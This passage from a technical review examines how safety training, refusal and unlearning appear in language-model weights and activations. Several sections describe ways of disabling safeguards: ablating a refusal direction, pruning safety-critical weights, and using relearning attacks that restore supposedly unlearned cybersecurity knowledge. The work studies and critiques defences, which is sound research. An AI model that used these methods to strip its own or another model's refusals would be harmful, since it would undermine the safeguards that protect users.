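The purer update also came from models that weren't very safe. Llama-2 7B had a harm score of 4.27 as a base model and 3.54 after this safety tuning, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model. A replication in Llama-3.2 1B used DPO on 10,000 safety preference examples instead, and all three weight experiments gave the same pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on supervised safety tuning.

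The projection and overlap formulas use only output directions, which is a more basic limitation. Suppose safety training adds u aᵀ to a weight matrix and maths training adds u bᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular. Both updates change the output only along u, so their output overlap is 1. But the first responds only to inputs along a and the second only to inputs along b, so their input overlap is 0. An input-side projection would separate the two updates perfectly, but no output-side projection could separate them.

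### Updates that respond to unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this kind of selectivity in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They built an artificial language in which each prompt combines operations with a text to apply them to. Whether a prompt counts as unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They taught small transformers to follow these instructions, then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning to make the models answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token.

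They took the SVD of the change in the first MLP matrix of the later layers. Activations from unsafe prompts aligned well with the update's top input directions, while the update had almost no effect on safe prompts. The update wrote mostly into the left null space of the old matrix, which contains the outputs that the matrix can't produce. In practice, they counted every direction outside those that hold 99% of the old matrix's energy as part of this null space. Activations from unsafe prompts therefore gained a component that the old weights couldn't have produced, and they formed a separate cluster.

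A large projection onto this null space is unsurprising by itself. The first MLP matrix in a standard small transformer maps into a space four times as wide, so the null space contains at least three quarters of the output dimensions. A random unit vector would have a component of length about √0.75, or 0.87, in the null space. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is stronger evidence, since the instruction-tuning update lay less in the null space than the safety updates did.

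Jain and colleagues also tested the update by adding α times the update to the original weights. As they increased α from 0 to 1 and beyond, safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart, and the models still did well on safe prompts. Values above 1 made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks activated the update about as little as safe prompts did, so the update seems to respond to features that are typical of the unsafe training prompts but that a harmful request can lack.

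Analyses of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, gave similar results. But they compare each pretrained model with its chat version, so the update includes instruction tuning as well as safety training. Experiments on the small models isolate safety training better.

### Dominant directions and contrastive directions

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in activations. They compared the dominant subspaces for maths problems with those for two sets of harmful text, BeaverTails questions and the toxic statements in ToxiGen. If harmful prompts shared a distinct subspace, the subspaces for the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the one for maths. In some models they overlapped less. The finding held across layers, with earlier token positions, and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced the maths problems.

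This seems to contradict a well-known result on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and each token position after the instruction, they computed a candidate refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then chose the candidate r that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

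With r scaled to unit length, they removed it from every activation x at every layer and token:

x′ = x − r rᵀx.

The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the original difference vector to the activations at one layer made them refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. Removing r from all the matrices that write to the residual stream has the same effect as removing it from the activations. If r is a typical direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, this edit removes only about 0.02% of the sum of each matrix's squared entries.

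The effect was also fairly specific to refusal. In Llama-3 70B, MMLU accuracy went from 79.9% to 79.8% and GSM8K accuracy from 91.2% to 90.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and it fell in the other models too. However, the direction doesn't completely control refusal. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with 63% of harmful requests when the prompt left out the model's default safety instructions, but with only 4% when it included them.

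Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that harmful and harmless prompts both produce activations with a standard deviation of 10 along the same 500 directions. Along another direction, r, the standard deviation is 1 and the group averages are +5 and −5. The top-500 subspaces of the two groups are identical, so their overlap is 1, with or without centring. A threshold at zero along r is five standard deviations from each average, so it separates the groups almost perfectly.

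Even if r replaced another direction in one of the subspaces, the overlap would change by at most 1/500, or 0.002.

"Linearly separable" can therefore mean that a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts, which is true in this example, or that safety occupies directions that other abilities don't use, which the example doesn't test. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the second property. They accept that a direction like r can control refusal in a given model, but argue that this doesn't establish a stable subspace that is unique to safety and survives fine-tuning.

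### The safety residual space

Comparing a model on the same prompts before and after safety training isolates more directly what the training adds. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples, with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The harmful examples included several kinds of jailbreak, and training cut the average harmfulness score of responses to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

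At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activation x, taken at the first generated token, to the new one:

new activation ≈ Wx + b.

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. They applied the SVD to W − I and called the span of its top input directions the safety residual space. This analysis excludes any shift that is the same for every prompt, because that shift is in b.

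After supervised training, a single direction explained nearly all of W − I in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed peaked around layer 20 of 32 and returned to one at the last layer, whereas after DPO it kept rising. This may be because supervised training taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and a choice between two labels needs only one direction at the output, while DPO trained the model to write varied refusals and answers.

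In the later layers, the strongest direction of this shift predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse, while the top directions of the trained model's ordinary activations did not. This supports the explanation above, since an analysis of dominant activation directions can miss a property that is clear when activations from before and after training are compared.

Pan and colleagues then removed individual directions while the supervised model was generating text. Removing the strongest direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Removing the sixth direction at layer 14 mainly affected one family of jailbreaks, which set up an imaginary scenario and tell the model to begin by agreeing. They also measured perplexity on ordinary instructions, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose from 6.59 to 7.04 after the first removal and to 7.32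 after the second. Perplexity before safety training was 7.10, so neither removal did much general damage.

The fitted map is less certain than these interventions. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, each output coordinate requires 4,097 fitted numbers, but the map was fitted to only 2,600 training prompts. Many different maps could fit those prompts exactly, so the number of directions found may depend on which one the fitting procedure produced.

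Other work suggests that refusal involves several directions. Pan and colleagues found directions that predicted refusal although they were nearly perpendicular to a direction like the one Arditi and colleagues used. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or information. However, adding any of them had similar effects, with the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

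### Separating safety from general ability

The projections that Ponkshe and colleagues used don't first exclude directions that matter for other abilities. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed how much excluding them can matter in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They collected the inputs X to each weight matrix W in two Llama-2 chat models while the model wrote refusals, and took the top output directions of WX as safety directions. They found utility directions in the same way from ordinary instructions.

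Removing just the single top safety direction from each matrix of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its average accuracy on six language tasks from 0.58 to 0.38. This supports the view that the strongest safety directions also serve general purposes. Wei and colleagues then removed only the part of the safety directions that was perpendicular to the utility directions:

ΔW = −(I − P_utility) P_safety W.

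With the top six safety directions and the top 96 utility directions, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under normal conditions, up from almost none, and its accuracy was still 0.58. This setting was chosen from a grid, which may make the separation between safety and utility look somewhat cleaner than it would on new prompts.

Linear classifiers could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using single attention heads, and this held for more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads. But removing the most accurate heads isolated safety less well than removing individual weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary instructions, so a component can carry information about harm without being responsible for refusal.

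After fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. Freezing the 48% of weights identified as most important for safety made no difference. This supports the same practical conclusion as Ponkshe and colleagues' work, that a defender can't preserve safety by protecting a fixed part of the model.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights behind a model's ability to produce harmful content, rather than directions behind its tendency to refuse. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful responses to estimate how much harder it would be to generate those responses if the weight were zero. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that were also important for harmless tasks.

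Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful responses under several jailbreaks by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. General abilities mostly survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless financial questions. Removing random weights of matching size didn't have this effect. Removing weights chosen from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. The method couldn't remove factual knowledge as selectively, so it doesn't isolate every ability.

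The separation seems to develop during alignment. In successive checkpoints of the openly documented OLMo 3 7B, disabling refusal made the separation collapse up to and including the SFT stage, but not from the DPO stage onwards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so most of the underlying knowledge was still there.

These results are consistent with the finding about dominant subspaces, because a sparse set of weights needn't have any dominant directions. 80,000 weights spread evenly over the 224 attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1 8B come to about 360 per matrix. If they lie in different rows and columns, they form a component of about rank 360 with a tiny share of the matrix's energy, so a top-k projection would mostly leave it out.

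### What would count against each side

The experiments show that the dominant output directions of an alignment update don't isolate safety, and that dominant activation directions don't isolate harmful prompts. This is narrower than the claim by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs", because the experiments don't rule out a safety subspace found with a contrastive method, on the input side, or after excluding directions that matter for other tasks.

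A successful filter for contaminated updates would be the clearest evidence against the broader claim. Researchers would choose a subspace using one set of harmful data, then remove it from the update of a model trained on maths mixed with a different set of harmful data. Safety would be separable in a useful sense if harm fell close to its original level, most of the maths gain remained, and random subspaces that removed the same amount of energy did much worse. The filter would also have to work on models fine-tuned after researchers chose the subspace.

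However, the structure that Jain, Pan, Arditi and their colleagues found might reflect something simpler than safety. Refusals are short and repetitive, and in the artificial language they were a single token. In Jain and colleagues' study, one direction accounted for 62% of the variance of unsafe activations after safety training, compared with 12% for safe ones, as might be expected when many prompts lead to nearly the same reply. A good control would train a model to answer every question about a topic such as cooking with a fixed phrase. If the update again acted selectively on those prompts, wrote into the null space and produced one dominant direction, the geometry would indicate that the model had learned a standard reply to a recognisable topic. The refusal direction would still control refusal, but it would be weak evidence that models represent safety separately.

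## Unlearning and relearning experiments

After unlearning, a model that no longer answers questions about a topic may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Its answers can be identical in both cases, so several groups have looked for a difference in its activations.

### Relearning as a test of removal

To find out whether knowledge survived unlearning, researchers fine-tune the model briefly and see how quickly the ability returns. Testing the model on the same facts used for fine-tuning is weak evidence, because any model would learn some of them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a stricter design that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. They make the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. On multiple-choice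 questions about cybersecurity, one unlearning method cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out questions was 54.6%, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

A second safeguard is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning ideally shouldn't bring back the forgotten content in the retrained model.

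Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a control at small scale. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

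This is the best reason to want a geometric test. The same models would be good for trying one, because the right answer is known.

### Four measures and four kinds of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for a geometric test in larger models. Their main experiments removed arXiv abstracts and GitHub code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen-2.5-7B. They used six methods from three families. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set (the material to remove), negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that material as a rejected answer, and random labelling trains on wrong tokens. Some versions add a term that protects other data. They made a single removal request or a series of up to 100, at several learning rates, and then fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

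They compared each model with the original, layer by layer, using four measures:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal components of the activations before and after.
- PCA shift is the movement of the average activation within the plane of the original model's first two principal components. Averaging its length over layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- CKA compares how the two models arrange the same prompts.
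- Diagonal Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. It is large for weights that strongly affect the output.

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning almost restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if accuracy on retained data collapses too. Of the four resulting classes, irreversible and non-catastrophic forgetting is the ideal and the hardest to achieve.

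A single unlearning request produced what the paper classifies as reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 after gradient ascent on Yi-6B, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent without a protective term cut accuracy by 13.5 points on the forget set and 11.5 points on retained data, which is closer to mild general damage than to targeted forgetting. The paper's reported drop of only 2% to 5% on retained data therefore doesn't apply to this method.

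The table gives results for Yi-6B after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent. Each cell shows the value after unlearning, followed by the value after relearning. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set, 65.5% on retained data and 39.6% on GSM8K.

| Learning rate | Forget set (%) | Retained data (%) | GSM8K (%) | Mean PCA distance, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 12.3 → 39.9 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
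| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 39.9 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 133 → 105 |

The GSM8K results are probably the strongest evidence of suppression. Brief fine-tuning on abstracts and code is unlikely to teach a model to solve school maths problems, so the ability must have survived even when accuracy was zero.

The forget-set results are weaker evidence because the model had just trained on those texts, and even a model that had never seen them would predict much of their wording. Relearning on unrelated data avoids the first problem. In a run at a learning rate of 0.000006, it raised forget-set accuracy from 0 to 65.7%, compared with 79.2% after relearning on the forget set itself. But without a control model that never trained on the forget set, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% comes from memory of those documents and how much comes from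 general skill with language and code.

At the highest learning rate, PCA similarity and CKA fell and stayed low after relearning, and the Fisher values of many weights remained far smaller than before. The change was irreversible, but the model had lost nearly all its abilities. Low similarity can therefore mean general damage, and determining whether the removal was targeted requires measuring performance on retained tasks.

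Comparing distances on the forget set and on retained data also helps show how selective the unlearning was. In this collapsed model, the mean PCA distance before relearning was 133 on the forget set and 121 on retained data, so the activations had moved about as far on both. A more selective method, discussed below, moved them 26 on the forget set and 8.4 on retained data.

### PCA similarity is a principal angle with k = 1

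The absolute value of PCA similarity is the cosine of the principal angle between two one-dimensional subspaces. Xu and colleagues keep the sign, so their values range from −1 to 1, and they interpret −1 as a reversal of direction. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −1 means that the two subspaces are identical. Taking the absolute value would solve this problem.

The instability of a single leading direction is harder to avoid. To explain their results, Xu and colleagues cite the Davis–Kahan theorem, the symmetric-matrix counterpart of Wedin's theorem. But when they average over layers, they drop the spectral gap from the formula, even though it can vary greatly between layers. Where the gap is small, the first two components can swap places, and PCA similarity then falls from 1 to 0 although the top-2 subspace is unchanged.

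The opposite error can occur when a few outlier coordinates dominate the activations, because the first component may then stay in place however much the others change. CKA has the same weakness.

### Does the distance predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues argue that a large PCA distance before relearning predicts that relearning will fail, when the amount and source of the relearning data are fixed. The results in the table fit this claim, but the learning rate alone would have predicted the same outcomes.

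The prediction fails across models and methods. Gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B by 25.9 but left forget-set accuracy at 75.2%, so a large distance needn't involve much forgetting. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a low learning rate produced a distance of 1.79, and relearning raised accuracy from 0.1% to 73.2%. NPO at a high learning rate produced a smaller distance, 1.26, yet accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. Dividing the distance by the typical spread of a model's activations might make different models comparable, but it wouldn't resolve the Llama discrepancy, because both runs started from the same model.

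Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested the measures independently on about 54 unlearning runs with three chat models. They correlated PCA similarity, PCA shift and CKA with the success of four attacks: steering the activations, giving examples in the prompt, adding an optimised suffix, and inferring from output probabilities whether the model had trained on a text. Only three of the 12 correlations survived correction for multiple testing, and none of those involved PCA shift. CKA predicted the success of steering and of the suffix attack, and PCA similarity predicted the success of examples in the prompt, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.43. Higher similarity went with easier recovery, as expected if unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. None of these attacks retrains the model, so the study doesn't directly test predictions about relearning,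 but it suggests that the correlations are too weak for the measures to be used to judge an individual model.

### Pushing activations towards a chosen direction

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's outputs, whereas representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Xiao and colleagues reversed in the cybersecurity test, acts on its activations. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU pushes the activations of forget-set tokens at one layer towards a fixed vector cu, where u is a random unit vector and c sets the vector's length. A second loss term penalizes changes to the activations of retained text.

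*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that if all the forget-set activations reach the target cu, later layers receive the same input for every question and must answer them all alike. This would also disrupt geometric measures. Near the target, each activation is cu plus a small remainder. Centring removes cu, so the first principal component describes only the remainders and may have little to do with the first component before unlearning. PCA similarity on the forget set could then be close to zero even though the weights of earlier and later layers still hold the knowledge.

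RMU also complicates comparisons between runs. In the version that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes, the entries of the target vector u are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before normalisation, so they are all positive. The expected product of two such entries is 1/4 and the expected square of one is 1/3, so two independent targets have a cosine of about 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Unrestricted random directions would be almost perpendicular. Two RMU runs might therefore seem to share an "unlearning direction" that comes entirely from how the targets are sampled.

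Xu and colleagues ran RMU on a series of removal requests and found the same pattern as with the other methods. At the two lower learning rates, relearning restored accuracy on the forget set to 78.5% or more. At the highest rate, accuracy recovered to 45.5% on the forget set and 56.8% on retained data. The lasting loss was therefore more selective than under gradient ascent, although before relearning, unlearning had cut accuracy on retained data to 5.1%.

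Peleg and colleagues conclude that RMU changes a model's internal geometry more than gradient ascent does. They replace names such as Harry Potter in a question with invented ones, subtract the resulting activation from the original, and measure how widely these differences scatter across questions. But in both Llama models, gradient ascent changed the scatter score more, by as much as 0.33, while RMU changed it by less than 0.01. RMU also barely affected the Llama models' answers, so these runs are poor evidence about what successful RMU does.

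Unlearning seems no more permanent when the target is meaningful instead of random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) pushed activations towards chosen concept directions. Fine-tuning on a few forgotten or related examples fully restored the knowledge, whereas unrelated examples didn't. Training on either biology or cybersecurity also restored knowledge of the other, which suggests that one shared change had blocked access to both instead of erasing them.

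### Changes outside the dominant directions

High similarity isn't proof of suppression either. Xiao and colleagues measured how far the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B moved along each principal component vₖ during unlearning, and how much of that movement relearning reversed:

recovery = (h_u − h_r)·vₖ / (h_u − h_o)·vₖ,

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. Unlearning moved activations mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less along the minor components. This is compatible with a PCA similarity near 1, because activations can move a long way along a line without turning it.

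Their linear approximation gives a reason. After T relearning steps, the recovery along a component with variance σₖ² is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c is a constant. By the time a strong component has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered about 2%. The same theory predicts that the squared change during unlearning is proportional to the variance. Relative to their normal spread, then, minor components move as much as dominant ones, and they look "largely unchanged" only in absolute terms.

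Xiao and colleagues used this to design a more durable unlearning method, which removes the mean and the top principal components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They added it to an existing method and compared it with removing the same number of middle or random directions. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with the top 32 directions removed, 36.9% with the middle ones and 37.6% with random ones. On biology questions, with eight directions removed, it was 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%, in the same order. The much smaller rise in accuracy they report during relearning exaggerates the benefit, because the two cybersecurity controls started at about 20%, which is below chance, and part of their rise only brought them back to chance.

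The advantage is modest, and adding the technique to plain RMU barely helped on cybersecurity. Still, the result shows why a measure with k = 1 can lead to the wrong conclusion. Unlearning that avoids the dominant directions resists relearning better, but it would probably leave PCA similarity high, which Xu and colleagues would interpret as a sign of reversible forgetting.

### Forgetting that relearning didn't reverse

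Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the ideal class using WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights, together with gradient ascent and a term that protects retained data. In the Yi-6B run with PCA distances of 26 and 8.4, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after relearning. However, accuracy on retained data fell by 14 points, a large drop for forgetting described as "non-catastrophic". They also used unrelated data for relearning in this run, and retained data in a similar one, whereas in their main experiments relearning on 10% of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Until WAGLE is shown to withstand relearning on forget-set data, the result supports no stronger description than their own, "seemingly irreversible".

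*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stronger case because its relearning data did come from the forgotten material. When fine-tuned on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000 steps. Little knowledge returned beyond what the fine-tuning supplied, though a different attack might recover more.

It's less clear what the activations should look like after true removal. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a base model, a version fine-tuned on new facts, and a version that had then unlearned some of them. The unlearned model was about as far from the base as the fine-tuned one, so it hadn't returned to its earlier state. But it was supposed to keep the rest of its fine-tuning, so even perfect removal would have left it some distance from the base. A better reference would be the same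 base model fine-tuned only on the facts it was meant to keep. Training that control takes little compute when the facts were introduced during fine-tuning, and it would show how much geometric difference to expect in a model that never learned the removed facts.

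## Experiments that restore or protect the original singular directions

Angles measured before and after training can show that the singular vectors of a model's weights rotated while the model lost an ability, but not that the rotation caused the loss. To test whether it did, researchers have restored the original singular vectors in fine-tuned models and tried to keep the vectors from rotating during training.

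The main restoration experiment is in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). OOD, or "out of distribution", refers to tasks that differ from the training data. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* is an earlier paper on the same experiment.

### Forgetting and recovery in a card game

The experiment uses a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In an altered version, used only for testing, they count as 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B went through SFT on example answers and then through reinforcement learning.

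Accuracy on the original game kept rising during SFT, but accuracy on the altered game peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* gives these scores for the altered game:

| Model | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The test has only 234 problems, so Qwen's decline is six problems, or about one standard error. Llama's decline of 20 problems is more convincing. Llama's peak score is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of many noisy scores, and the checkpoints on either side scored 15.8% and 15.0%.

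"Forgetting" also needs a qualification here, because later SFT reduced an ability that early SFT had produced. At checkpoint 10, Llama scored 0% on the altered game, mostly because its answers had the wrong format. Jin and colleagues also observe that the model became worse at giving the face cards their new values, so it may have overfitted to one rule without losing any skill in arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning (RL) helped only after a moderate amount of SFT. In a Qwen run with GRPO, RL raised accuracy on the altered game when it started from any of the eight SFT checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered accuracy when it started from any of the five between 1,200 and 1,600. The best accuracy after RL was 19.7%, the same as SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 100. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because it rewards any correct equation, whereas SFT penalises correct equations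 that differ from the example answer. They also speculate that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, which would explain why it fails after too little or too much SFT.

### Restoring the vectors by layer and by rank

To find out what changed between the peak and the end of SFT, Jin and colleagues built two hybrids of the query, key, value and MLP matrices:

old values, new vectors: U_end Σ_peak V_endᵀ

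new values, old vectors: U_peak Σ_end V_peakᵀ

Restoring the original singular vectors had a much larger effect on both versions of the game than restoring the original singular values, which had a negligible effect. The difference was especially large in Llama. One test restored the vectors in stages starting from the first layer, and the other started from the largest singular value.

In Llama, restoring the first 10 layers and the last five recovered accuracy on the altered game. In the test by rank, the recovery came from restoring the top 768 and the last 1,024 of 4,096 vectors. Accuracy on the original game fell significantly once the restoration covered the first 30 layers or the top 2,560 vectors. Qwen's accuracy on the original game also fell, after 25 layers or 2,048 vectors. Its accuracy on the altered game changed little, which is unsurprising because it had little to recover.

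*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* took the old vectors from the pretrained model instead. It reports that restoring the top 20% of directions, or the first 25% of layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance on the altered game. In the reverse test, putting the vectors from the end of SFT into the RL-trained model lowered Llama's accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6%. Qwen's fell from 19.8% to 19.0%, or about two problems.

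*Least but not Last* (2026) provides some independent evidence that both ends of the spectrum matter. It fine-tuned different groups of singular components and found that, with long training or high learning rates, tuning those at either end caused more forgetting than tuning those in the middle. However, it attributes this to damage to the main singular values, which Jin and colleagues found to be nearly constant.

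### Old vectors nearly give back the old weights

The constant singular values undermine the causal interpretation. Because multiplying by orthogonal matrices doesn't change a matrix's norm,

‖U_peak Σ_end V_peakᵀ − W_peak‖ = ‖Σ_end − Σ_peak‖.

If training barely changed the singular values, restoring all the original singular vectors almost recreates the old matrix, while restoring the original values instead leaves the matrix just as close to W_end. The two tests therefore roughly compare the old checkpoint with the new one, and restoring the vectors will reverse almost any change in behaviour, whatever caused it.

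The reverse test fits this reading. Putting the SFT vectors into the RL model should nearly recreate the SFT model, which scored 9.0% for Llama and 17.1% for Qwen. The resulting hybrids scored 10.6% and 19.0%, each within about five problems of the SFT model's score.

Most small updates rotate the singular vectors far more than they change the singular values, so stable singular values are not specific to forgetting either. To first order, only the diagonal entries of U₀ᵀΔW V₀, the matrix that Qi and colleagues analysed, change the singular values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, those entries would hold about 0.02% of a random update's energy.

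Partial restoration is more informative because it tests which part of the change matters. Restoring by layer is straightforward, but restoring by rank combines old singular vectors above the cut-off with new ones below it, and these may not be orthogonal. In the earlier example of a small spectral gap, training turned the top direction of a 2×2 matrix by 42 degrees while changing the weights by only about 1%. Restoring only that direction would produce a matrix about 67 times as far from the original as the trained matrix is. A loss of accuracy after partial restoration may therefore come from the edit itself.

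### How far the vectors turned

The reported angles are inconsistent. Each paper plots principal angles for one matrix in the first layer, a key matrix in one paper and an MLP matrix in the other. In both plots, the angles start at about 25 to 30 degrees and rise to 90, and the SFT and RL curves are almost identical.

These are the angles expected between unrelated subspaces. Llama's key matrix gives a 1,024-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, and random-matrix theory predicts a smallest angle of 30 degrees. For the MLP matrix, which has 4,096 output directions in a 14,336-dimensional space, it predicts 25 degrees. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000001 is very unlikely to erase all similarity to the starting weights, so the plots probably contain an error.

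A table in the revised paper reports more plausible rotations after SFT. They are below 1 degree for every subspace up to the top 384 directions and 13.9 degrees for the top 512. The table also includes a preliminary version of SFT that protects the top directions. The measured rotation was zero for subspaces up to the top 256 directions, but accuracy on the altered game still fell from 17.1% at checkpoint 300 to 7.7% at checkpoint 1,200. With ordinary SFT, accuracy fell to 4.7%. Protection may have helped a little, but most of the forgetting occurred without any measured rotation of those directions.

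It's also unclear whether RL moves the model back towards its earlier state. Jin and colleagues report that activations were further from those at the peak after RL than they had been at the end of SFT. RL apparently recovered accuracy without restoring the earlier activations.

### Controls for the restoration test

A better test would compare restorations of equal size. Let D = W_end − W_peak. One version of the model would lose the part of D that lies in the top singular directions of W_peak. A second would lose a part with the same norm in randomly chosen directions, and a third would lose the same amount by shrinking all of D uniformly. If all three recovered performance on the altered game equally well, only the amount of change removed would matter. If the first did much better, it would also matter that the change was removed from the top directions.

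Even that result wouldn't show that rotation itself is harmful. As the appendix to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* notes, an attention head's value and output matrices can rotate in ways that cancel out. The effect must therefore depend on which rotation occurs. A useful test would start from the peak checkpoint and add random updates that rotate the top subspaces by the same angles as SFT did. If the model stayed accurate on the altered game, the angle alone couldn't explain the forgetting.

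*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) makes part of the first comparison for other tasks. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and found 30 cases in which a score on another benchmark fell by at least three points. Moving all the weights part of the way back to the base model recovered 76% of the lost performance on average. Their method, which keeps only the strongest singular components of each update, recovered 81%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. It was clearly better at preserving incidental improvements, keeping 73% of them compared with 56%. Shrinking the whole update uniformly therefore reversed most of the damage without targeting rotation specifically, although the two methods didn't remove equal amounts of the update.

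None of these tests isolates another possible cause of forgetting, the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' output probabilities on the new task. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, attributes forgetting to this divergence and finds that RL forgets less than SFT even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. Rotation could accompany the divergence without causing the forgetting. Comparing checkpoints with equal divergence but different rotation would help separate the two explanations.

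The matrices chosen for restoration may also not include every source of forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates forgetting in the output embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. In its three experiments, removing the strongest shared direction of change did little to reduce forgetting, which stayed at 0.98 to 1.10 times its previous level. Removing everything except that direction increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

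### Penalising change during training

A penalty during training avoids the awkward hybrid matrices. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Jin, Ni and colleagues write the change to each matrix in terms of its original singular vectors:

U₀ᵀ(W − W₀)V₀ = [A, B; C, D],

where A is the k by k block for the top k input and output directions. They add λ‖A‖² to the training loss, with k = 768 and λ = 1 by default.

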